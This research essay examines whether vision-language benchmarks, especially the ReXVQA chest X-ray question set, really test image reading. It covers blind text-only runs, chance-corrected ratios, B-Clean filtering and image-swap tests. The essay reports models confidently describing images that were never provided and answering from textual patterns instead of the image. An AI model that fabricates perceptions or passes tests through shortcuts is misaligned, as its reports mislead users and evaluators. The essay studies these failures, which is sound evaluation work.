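*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. A study is one examination, sometimes with several views, and comes with a radiologist's written report. The dataset has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 studies, or roughly four per study. About 573,000 of the questions are for training, and another 41,007 form a test set whose answers the team keeps private.

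GPT-4o wrote the questions in two steps. It first turned each report into bullet points, keeping both normal and abnormal findings. It then turned the bullet points into questions, each with an answer key, three distractors and an explanation. The team revised the instructions twelve times in response to radiologists' comments.

Pal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reports but not the X-rays, because a model that receives an image may invent findings in it. GPT-4V, for example, working from an image alone, reported contrast dye in brain scans that had none. But writing questions from the report alone doesn't establish that the X-ray shows the answer, or that anyone needs the X-ray to find it.

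Reports have an advantage over ordinary captions because ruling things out is part of a radiologist's job, whereas people rarely mention what is missing from a photo. In ReXVQA, 36.5% of questions are about absent findings and 36.1% are about findings that are present. Most of the rest ask for a likely diagnosis (20.9%) or a location (6.1%), and a few ask about measurements.

### The automatic checks

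Each question then had to pass seven validators. Four of them check structure: whether all the required fields exist, whether they hold the right type of data, whether the options and explanation have the right format, and whether any field is empty. The other three check content. A question should require knowledge of radiology that a simple internet search wouldn't supply, it should call for interpretation and not just recall, and its answer should agree with clinical guidelines. Each validator gives a 1 or a 0, and the question passes only if

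v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄ × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ = 1

where the v's are the structural checks and the c's the content checks. Other programs removed questions that were too easy, questions that nearly repeated another one, and questions that might identify a patient.

None of the seven validators checks whether a model can answer the question without seeing the X-ray. The rule about internet searches is the closest to a leakage test, but it tests whether a question requires expertise, and a language model can have a lot of medical expertise without seeing any X-ray.

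### What the radiologists found

In a first review of 120 questions, experts found four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 13 | 10.8% |
| Unnecessary comparison with an earlier scan | 8 | 6.7% |
| Clinical validity needs improvement | 6 | 5.0% |
| Findings that the report doesn't mention | 4 | 3.3% |

If no question had more than one fault, about a quarter of the sample needed correction. The comparisons come from the reports, where radiologists often note whether something has grown or shrunk since the last scan, which a single X-ray can't show. The invented findings were not in the reports, and GPT-4o added them even though it was given the text.

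Pal and colleagues responded by cross-checking the questions against the reports, removing comparisons and questions with several valid answers, and rewriting GPT-4o's instructions again. They then reported only two errors in 300 questions, and one case in 200 where the question and the X-ray didn't match. That is a large improvement, but with samples this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%, or nearly 17,000 questions in the whole set.

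It is less clear how much of the dataset an expert read. The June 2025 version describes a review of 100 questions in every 1,000, which would come to about 70,000 if the team had applied it throughout. The version that Pal and colleagues published with the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026 gives a total of 520 questions, fewer than one in a thousand, reviewed by a single board-certified radiologist. The later version also reports the same fault percentages for a sample of 220 questions, where the earlier one had 120. Three of the four percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 220, but all four do out of 120, so the earlier figure is probably right.

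### Why absent findings were the most fragile

The most common fault was questions with several valid answers, and most of these asked about absent findings. Suppose a report reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space.) From this report, a language model might generate the question "Which of these findings is absent?", with "pneumothorax" as the answer key and "pleural effusion", "rib fracture" and "lung nodule" as distractors.

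The report doesn't mention a rib fracture or a nodule, most likely because the patient had neither, so three of the four options are probably correct. To have a single right answer, the question needs three distractors that the patient does have, but this patient has only one and a healthy patient has none. Questions about findings that are present are much easier to write, because one true finding can be paired with many false ones.

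A writer can repair the question by asking about one finding at a time, as in "What does this X-ray show about pneumothorax?" The options might be "no pneumothorax", "a small one on the left", "a large one on the right" and "one on both sides". Only one of these can be right, so the repair removes the label noise. But it introduces answer leakage, because most people who have a chest X-ray don't have a pneumothorax, and the first option is a good guess for anyone who knows that.

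### The headline result

Pal and colleagues tested eight existing models on the private test set. MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter Google model specially trained on medical images and text, scored 83.24%. The next best, Janus-Pro-7B, scored 66.56%.

Three radiology residents, in their third or fourth year of specialist training, also answered a random sample of 200 cases. The residents scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, and MedGemma scored 83.84%. The paper presents this as the first time AI has consistently exceeded expert human performance in reading chest X-rays.

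The claim is strong for the size of the study. All the published percentages fit a total of 198 questions, so the team probably dropped two. On that basis, MedGemma answered 166 correctly and the best resident 153. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +14 percentage points. MedGemma's lead over the residents' average of 70.9% is much better supported. The readers were also still in training, although the June version calls them radiologists in several places.

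The sample also may not represent the full test well. A model's score on a random sample of 198 questions should usually fall within about 7 points of its score on the full test. But Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, scored 77.78% on the sample and 65.55% on the full test, and Phi-3.5, a smaller one, scored 37.88% and 47.49%. MedGemma's two scores agree closely, so its result is probably sound. The residents answered only the sample, so their score can't be checked in the same way.

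Pal and colleagues describe strong agreement among the three residents, although each disagreed with the answer key on between 23% and 34% of the questions. The residents must often have chosen the same answer that the key marked wrong. The X-rays may have been hard enough to mislead all three, or the reports may have contained conclusions that can't be drawn from the images alone, perhaps because the original radiologist knew the patient's history. The reviewers counted two errors in 300, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation if they mainly checked that each key was consistent with its report.

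### A model that never received an X-ray

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested how well a model could answer the questions from their text alone. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. It was released nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the questions in its original training. The team removed the images from 100,000 of the public training questions and fine-tuned the model on the text, in three passes on a single desktop machine.

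On the held-out questions, this model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Asadi and colleagues report that it also beat the human readers' average by "more than 10%". If they mean the three residents' average of 70.9%, the model scored at least 78%, or at least 81% if the margin is in percentage points. Asadi and colleagues also say that it ranked first on the benchmark, which would put it above MedGemma's 83.24% if MedGemma was in the ranking.

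Random guessing would give 25%. The model's score can't come from memorised test answers either, because the test questions were new to it and concerned X-rays it had no access to. The score must come from medical knowledge and from regularities that the training and test questions share. This test applies the same idea as the stress test that Brown and colleagues ran on VSI-Bench, but uses a ready-made training set instead of the folds.

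Pal and colleagues' own results contain hints of such regularities. The table gives accuracy by type of question for MedGemma and three general-purpose models.

| Question type | Share of test | MedGemma | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eagle2 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent findings | 37.6% | 85.0 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 79.5 |
| Findings present | 35.2% | 85.2 | 62.2 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Likely diagnosis | 20.9% | 76.7 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
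| Location | 5.8% | 83.5 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| Measurements | 0.4% | 80.5 | 46.9 | 57.0 | 22.2 |

Phi-3.5 is not far above chance at choosing which finding is present, yet it gets nearly 80% of the questions about absent findings right, even though both tasks require interpreting the same kind of X-ray. A model that tends to choose the option reporting nothing wrong would show this pattern, because that option is usually correct in questions about absent findings but not in questions about present ones. MedGemma's medical training gives it a 23-point lead over Gemini on present findings but no lead on absent ones.

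In the detailed results, six of the seven general-purpose models scored between 98.9% and 100% on questions labelled "skeletal structures". One of them, Phi-3.5, scored 99.8% on these questions but only 28% on those about lung volume and 51% on those about the collarbone. The percentages imply that the skeletal category has more than 700 questions, so the high scores aren't luck. Perhaps nearly all of the questions have the same kind of answer, such as "no acute abnormality". Healthy bones may also be easy to recognise. Only a blind run on these questions could distinguish between the two explanations.

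(The overall scores are less reliable than the scores by type. Weighting the types by their size reproduces MedGemma's 83.2%, but it gives Gemini 70.8%, where Pal and colleagues list 63.3%. MedGemma's real lead over Gemini may be 12 points and not 20.)

### How a leaking question passes every check

The repaired question about pneumothorax would pass every step of the process. It has four properly formatted options, and only one is correct. An internet search can't establish what this patient's X-ray shows, and someone who answers from the image has to interpret it. The key agrees with the report and with clinical practice. A radiologist who opens the X-ray to check the match will find no pneumothorax, which agrees with the key.

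All of these checks test whether the answer is right. The image check tests whether the X-ray agrees with the key, but a question can pass it even if someone could guess the key without seeing the X-ray. The reviewers' 0.5% rate of mismatched images therefore suggests that label noise is low but gives no information about leakage.

More careful reviewers might have caught questions whose wording reveals the answer, but not patterns spread across the dataset. Someone who reads one question about pneumothorax can't tell that "no pneumothorax" may be the correct answer in most of the others. Even a reviewer who read all 520 questions would have a poor sense of which phrases tend to appear in the correct option, while a language model can learn fairly weak tendencies from 100,000 examples. Removing near-duplicate questions doesn't help much either, because two questions can follow the same pattern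 without closely resembling each other.

Pal and colleagues tested eight models but not GPT-4o, and they argue that leaving it out keeps the evaluation free of data leakage and of advantages for any particular model. This does prevent GPT-4o from earning points by repeating its own mistakes. But if GPT-4o tends to write correct options in a recognisable way, any model that reads the options can benefit.

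Keeping the test answers private did not help either. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the test, but the private questions probably share the same patterns as the public ones. Although they came from different reports, the team made both sets with the same instructions and language model. Asadi and colleagues recommend private benchmarks, among other measures, as a remedy for contamination. Their own result on ReXVQA is a reason to doubt that privacy is enough when the builder also publishes half a million similar questions.

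### Did MedGemma use the X-rays?

The text-only model's result doesn't show whether MedGemma used the images, because the two models were prepared differently. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 ReXVQA questions with their answer keys. Pal and colleagues evaluated MedGemma as Google had released it, without training it on the dataset, so it had no comparable chance to learn which kinds of answer tend to be correct in GPT-4o's questions. MedGemma may have reached a similar score by using the images. Asadi and colleagues likewise say that they don't claim models never use images.

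Some evidence suggests that MedGemma used the images. Its image encoder had been trained on chest X-rays, and its biggest advantages over Gemini are on questions about findings that are present, their location and measurements. Gemini also had access to the cues that any good language model could exploit, so those cues can't explain the lead. Medical knowledge might explain part of it, though, because MedGemma's language model had also been trained on medical data and may be better at predicting which findings are common and which tend to occur together.

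The comparison with the residents is less well supported. A score of 83.84% would be strong evidence of skill at reading X-rays if the questions could only be answered by looking at them. But a model that isn't shown the X-rays can beat the residents' average, so MedGemma's lead could come from better reading, better guessing or both. The residents can guess too, but they may be less inclined to, since their training teaches them to look for rare findings rather than assume they are absent.

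The same problem will be worse for models fine-tuned on ReXVQA's public questions. Their scores could rise sharply with little improvement in reading X-rays. Something similar may have happened with the video model that Brown and colleagues trained on VSI-Bench's templates.

The missing measurements for MedGemma are its score without the X-rays and its answers when each X-ray is replaced with another patient's. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses this replacement test on other chest X-ray questions.

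## Scores with the image taken away

Besides training their text-only model on ReXVQA, Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models on six other tests without images, and the models kept most of their accuracy. Some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, and the models might still use the image, when they have it, for some of the questions they answered without it.

### Four frontier models on six tests

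Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. Three of the tests are medical: VQA-RAD (the radiology set of Lau and colleagues), MicroVQA, which is about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions. The others are MMMU-Pro and two video tests, VideoMMMU and VideoMME. The team ran each model with and without the images and divided one score by the other:

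mirage score = blind accuracy / accuracy with images

A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. The four models had average mirage scores between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's blind accuracy on every test was larger than the accuracy the images added, but two of the nine blind counts they list, which cover three models on three tests, contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right blind and 68.8% with images, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it went from 37.9% to 77.8%, a gain of 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Pro depends on images more than the claim implies.

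### Leaving out the image without saying so

The blind runs used the same instructions as the ordinary ones, so the model was not told that the image was missing. For MicroVQA, it was told that it was an expert in microscopy, should answer from the microscope image and must choose an option.

Models asked about a missing image often answer as if they could see it, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. They sent models 200 questions about nonexistent images and had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described an image more than 60% of the time. For most models, this rose to 90–100% when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3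 Pro counted 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

Test builders who look for questions a model can answer without the image often tell the model that the image is missing. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), for example, the text-only prompt states that no image is available. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both with the image silently omitted and with a notice that it had been removed, plus a request to "take your best guess" and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the added text on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 did better with the silent omission in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and worse in 5, a split that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

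Their explanation is that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question, but when it assumes there is an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the test. This may be right, but besides changing the model's information about the image, the added sentences required a written reason and contradicted the rest of the instructions, which still told the model to use the image. Trying several wordings would help separate these effects. A builder who screens questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that it can answer without the image.

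Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that blind answers come from two processes. Sometimes the question's text makes one answer likely, and sometimes the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compared the probability that a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, assigned to the right answer after the full question with the probability it assigned after the bare prompt "What is the answer?" On average, the full question multiplied this probability by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and cut it by about a third on VQA-RAD. The models they studied still answered most VQA-RAD questions as if they had the image, so helpful text can't explain all of this behaviour. The two-process explanation is a hypothesis that they haven't yet tested by intervening inside a model.

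The instructions in the six-test study also named the dataset. In a separate check, Asadi and colleagues found that telling Gemini 3 Pro its questions came from MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM raised its blind accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the structure of these public datasets in training, and perhaps some of the test questions. The name could also help simply by suggesting the subject and the style of answer. Ordinary users don't name a benchmark when they upload a picture, so blind scores may be higher when the prompt names the dataset than they would be for the same questions in normal use.

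### Correcting for chance

Lucky guesses can inflate a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. A mirage score of 75% therefore doesn't show that three quarters of what a model can do on a test requires no images. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used has only yes/no questions, so a model that guesses at random without the scans would get about 50% right. If it gets 70% right with the scans, its mirage score is 71%, even though it can't work out any of the answers without them.

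Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level c from both scores before dividing:

corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

This follows from a simple model of guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c

and therefore k = (a − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the blind k by the k with images cancels the 1 − c and leaves the corrected ratio.

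The correction makes a large difference for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. These are its results on the multiple-choice parts of five tests:

| Test | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
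| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

After correcting for guessing, MathVerse is easier to answer without the image than BLINK. The 95% intervals for the corrected ratios are 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse and 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK. The raw ratios are about the same because BLINK has fewer options per question, and guessing accounts for nearly all of its blind score. On MMStar the corrected ratio is about zero.

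The same formula can be applied to the counts that Asadi and colleagues published. Chance is 25% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro they used and 20% on the two medical tests, which have five options. Each cell gives the raw ratio, then the corrected one.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.73 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
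| MicroVQA | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.25 |

The average falls from 0.63 to 0.47. That is still a lot for tests of visual understanding, but it is well short of 70–80%. Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest scores with images, also keeps the smallest share without them. (Some of this could come from declining to answer, which counts as a mistake.)

The corrected ratio becomes useless when a model barely beats chance with the image. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% on a set of questions where chance was 26.8%, and its corrected ratio was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. The ratio also depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, which has yes/no answers, Qwen's ratio is −0.26 if chance is set at 50% and 0.79 if it is set at zero, as it would be for free-form answers.

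### Blind runs of late-2026 models

Several teams have tested newer models without the images, mostly on tests of perception, and found much larger drops in score. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions from ten sets and reduced each to two options, so that chance is 50% throughout. Models scored 57% to 94% with the images and 49% to 60% without them. GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. Its corrected ratio is 0.11, while its raw ratio of 0.61 greatly understates how much the images mattered.

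In *CueClash* (2026), a test of reasoning about how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% with the image and 50.3% from the text alone. It scored 95.5% when the prompt gave the objects' ground coordinates in place of the image. So the 50.3% score came from missing information rather than an inability to work without a picture.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, three attempts at each of 522 tasks without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. One question asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly answered that the director was too far away, though it had no way of knowing that without the image. Many of the blind passes were on questions with only two plausible answers.

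In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two other models answered 4,751 questions with and without images. Images raised accuracy by 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, which asks exam-style medical questions. The gain on MedXpertQA-MM was 17 to 40 points for the three models in Asadi and colleagues' counts, so it depends a good deal on the model and the set-up. But DocVQA would be hard to answer without images whichever model was reasonably chosen, because the answer is usually printed on the missing page.

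GPT-5.5 also returned many empty responses when the image was missing. An empty response is arguably the best one, but it scores zero, so a model that often declines to answer will seem to depend on images more than one that always guesses.

### Removing every question that any model got right

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing tests. Each model under comparison first answers the whole test without the images. The procedure then removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

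They applied this to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it removed about three quarters of each test. But a single lucky guess by any of the three is enough to remove a question. If n models all guess independently at random, the expected share removed is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

which is 57.8% for three models with four options and 48.8% with five.

| Test | Questions | Removed by B-Clean | Removed by three random guessers |
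|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

The models clearly did better than random guessers, but random guessing alone would have caused most of the removals. Each model added to the comparison increases the share of questions removed by chance. Ten random guessers would remove 94% of the questions in a flawless four-option test.

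Without the images, the three models scored 43.8%, 44.9% and 32.1% on MicroVQA. If their correct answers were independent of one another, at least one model would have been right on 79.0% of the questions, and the actual figure was 77.0%. There was therefore little sign of a fixed group of questions that all three could answer from the text alone. It seems more likely that the text of many questions ruled out an option or two, and each model then picked from the rest. On MMMU-Pro, independent answers would have given 85.5%, but the actual figure was 75.3%, so more of the same questions were easy for all three models.

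Repeating the run without images would separate lucky guesses from questions the model can actually solve blind. B-Clean's rule would remove 67 tasks if applied to GPT-6 Astra's three attempts in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, while a rule that required all three attempts to pass would remove 4. The filters for PMC-VQA and CaptionQA already repeat each question with the options in a different order each time.

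### Below chance on the cleaned test

The table gives the models' accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 questions in the cleaned MicroVQA correctly. Random guessing would get 48 right on average, and 37 or fewer about one time in twenty. The low score could be chance, but the way B-Clean selects questions is a better explanation.

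The cleaned test keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 ignored images completely and always gave the same answer to the same question, it would therefore score 0% on this test, not the 20% expected from random guessing. Its low score suggests that it often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it on these 240 questions. The score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is worse than a random guesser at reading microscope images.

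Wrong answer keys probably pull the scores down too, because questions with false keys tend to survive this kind of screen, as Guo found.

B-Clean also removes many questions for which a model did need the image. Gemini 3 Pro got about 717 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions right with images and 335 without them, so at least 382 of its answers must have gone from wrong to right when it received the image. It got only about 56 questions right in the cleaned test, so no more than that many of the 382 can be in it. B-Clean removed the other 300 or more because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked the right option without the image.

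Asadi and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three tests after cleaning, and take this as a sign that blind solving had distorted the original rankings. But the two models are only 5 questions apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and 10 apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, where they were almost tied before cleaning. Differences this small could easily reverse in another run.

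The team says that B-Clean can miss compromised questions, that its scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a test is bad. They left out an optional step here that would train a text-only model to find further patterns, much as they did with ReXVQA.

### Right with the image and right without it

Even a perfectly reliable blind run doesn't show that a model guesses when it has the image. Most people asked for the colour of a fire engine would say red without a photo, but if they had the photo, they would look at it and notice if the fire engine was yellow.

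GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with images and 47.9% without. Leaving aside random variation, the images must have made the difference on at least 28.1% of the questions. The model could have used the images for all, some or none of the other 47.9 points. So 47.9 points is a rough upper limit on inflation, and the true figure could be much lower.

A low blind score doesn't prove that a model learned to use images either. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 points when the test included the diagrams but by only 3.6 points when it didn't. Another copy, trained with a blank grey rectangle in place of every diagram, improved by 12.5 points when the test included the real ones. So about half of the first copy's improvement didn't require any diagrams in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%.

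The copy trained without images probably became better at reasoning, or at presenting its answers, and used that skill on what it could already read from a diagram. To attribute a gain to better vision, a developer needs a training run without images as well as a test without them.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Changing the image so that the right answer changes is a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, does this with yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The team recorded a system's answer to a question, such as whether the X-ray shows a pleural effusion, then asked the same question about another patient's X-ray. In a same-label swap, both patients match on that finding, so the right answer stays the same, while in an opposite-label swap they differ, so the right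 answer reverses.

The table covers six of the eight systems. Accuracy is measured on all 2,548 questions with the original X-rays. The last two columns show the percentage of each system's correct answers that changed after each kind of swap.

| System | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
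| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

(The other two are DeepSeek-R1-7B, which also receives only text, and RAD-DINO, an image classifier that does not read questions.)

Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 changed their answers about twice as often when the X-ray was swapped for one with a different finding as when it was swapped for another patient's X-ray with the same finding. Their answers therefore depend on something in the X-ray that correlates with the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral sometimes changed its answer, but about equally often for both kinds of swap, so it responded to changes in the image but not to the finding.

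Ordinary accuracy doesn't show these differences. The text-only version of MedGemma scored higher than two systems that received the X-rays. On 80 cases where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On 200 cases, half of which had the finding, the two radiologists who read them scored 82% and 86%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. MedGemma had outscored the human readers on ReXVQA, but those readers were trainees and the questions had a different format.

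### Why removal can mislead

The same study also tried removing the X-ray, or replacing it with noise or a photo of a cat. With the noise or the cat, every answer that Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 gave to a question about a finding was "no". That is a sensible answer when the image is a cat, but it makes the score meaningless, because the score is then just the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". Raising that share from 40% to 80% would double the score without any change in how the model uses X-rays.

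With no image at all, Gemma-4 declined every question about a finding, while Qwen3-VL kept 64.3% of its correct answers and MedGemma-1.5 kept 42.4%. Qwen3-VL therefore seems to depend on the X-ray much less than MedGemma-1.5 does, but the difference was much smaller when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. In that test, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 changed 48.4% and 53.5% of their correct answers, respectively. Removing the image mainly measures a model's default answers. Swapping it keeps the question the same and still provides a real X-ray, so a model that always gives its default answer won't change that answer when the finding changes.

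Swapping images has limits too, because two patients differ in many ways. When the answer changes, the model may be responding to a chest tube or another disease that tends to accompany the finding, rather than to the finding itself. Gemma-4 left 46% of its correct answers unchanged after an opposite-label swap, but it may have misread the second X-ray in some of those cases rather than ignored the image.

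To test whether the systems used the right part of the X-ray, the team blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that followed the finding. Blacking out an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image spot on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. The marked area therefore matters, but the systems often gave the same answer without it. Two radiologists who read some of the covered X-rays also kept most of their correct answers (62% and 87%), perhaps because signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area.

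### Changing one detail

Editing a single detail avoids some of the problems with swapping whole images. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, built 687 pairs of pictures in which one small edit, such as a weight going from 8 kg to 4 kg, changes the answer to a question. They counted how often a model got both pictures right and, among the pairs where it got at least one right, how often it gave the same answer to both.

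| Model | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, gave the same answer for both pictures in half of these pairs, and the 2026 models in the table did this much less often. Kimi K2.6 hardly ever repeated an answer but got both pictures right less than half the time. Its answers depended on the images but were often wrong. Most of the pictures are computer-generated puzzles, so the results may not apply to photos or medical scans.

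Frontier models also depend heavily on the images in *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of decisions in the laboratory. On 100 questions about organic chemistry, giving GPT-5.5 images from the wrong experiment cut its score from 43.5% to 19.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 43.7% to 22.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 39.0% to 17.2%. The wrong images may have misled the models, so the drop doesn't measure how much the right ones help. Running the same questions without images would show how well the models do with the text alone.

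## Scores after faulty questions are removed or reformatted

Another way to estimate inflation is to fix the test without changing the images and measure how much the scores change. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, did this for 33 public datasets, using 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. They released the resulting suite, DatBench, in January 2026, and the company DatologyAI also used it to test its curated training data. The team built DatBench in four steps, each of which changes the scores for reasons only partly related to vision.

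### Taking away the options

Joshi and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions where they could, so that models had to write their own answers. A language model then judged whether each answer meant the same as the answer key. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the average accuracy of the 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

Lucky guesses account for only 7 or 8 of the 37 points, since correcting for chance with four options turns 77.56% into about 70%. Options also let a model rule out absurd answers or recognise a term it couldn't have produced. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the test is for, since picking the right label for part of a diagram still takes some visual skill. Some questions also become ambiguous without their options. For example, if a food web diagram contains three predators and the answer key lists only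 one, a model can correctly name another and be marked wrong.

Some questions had to keep their options, such as puzzles where the answer is the next picture in a series. For these, the team repeated each question with the options rotated and gave the point only if the model was right every time. A model guessing at random among four options would be right on all four rotations about 0.4% of the time. The rule also penalizes unreliable models, since one that is right 90% of the time on each rotation, independently, would get only 66% of the points.

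### Twenty-seven chances to guess

In the next step, all 27 models answered the questions without the images. The team dropped any open-ended question that even one model got right. This rule and similar ones for other formats removed 54% of all questions, and 72.07% of those in the "general" group. Some of the removed questions clearly didn't need an image, such as one asking how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30. Others had a very likely answer, such as "white" for the colour of a toilet.

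People wrote the questions in VQA v2, which supplies 214,354 of the 220,413 general questions. Even if the team dropped every general question from other sources, it must also have dropped at least 71% of those from VQA v2.

However, this filter has the same weakness as B-Clean, because one model's lucky guess is enough to remove an open-ended question. If each of 27 models independently has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, at least one will do so 75% of the time. A yes/no question would almost certainly be removed. The 72% is therefore closer to the share of questions that at least one model can get right without the image. The 43% scored by the question-only model that Goyal and colleagues trained on VQA v2 is a better guide to how much one model can gain from the text.

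For multiple-choice questions, Joshi and colleagues allowed for guessing by setting higher thresholds. In MMBench, for example, they removed a question only if more than six models answered it correctly. But 27 random guessers would average 6.75 right answers on a four-option question, and more than six would be right 53% of the time. The real share of questions removed because of lucky guesses is probably lower, because models often make the same guess, but the filter must still have removed many sound questions.

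### A judge for the questions that every model failed

In the third step, GPT-5.2 checked every question that all 27 models got wrong. It received the image, the question and the answer key, and decided whether the question was ambiguous, the key was wrong or the image was too blurred. The team discarded the question if any of these applied. The table covers seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Failed by all models | Discarded as faulty |
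|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 57.7% | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 51.2% | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 49.4% | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 35.6% | 17.2% |
| OCR-VQA | 100,424 | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| VQA v2 | 214,354 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

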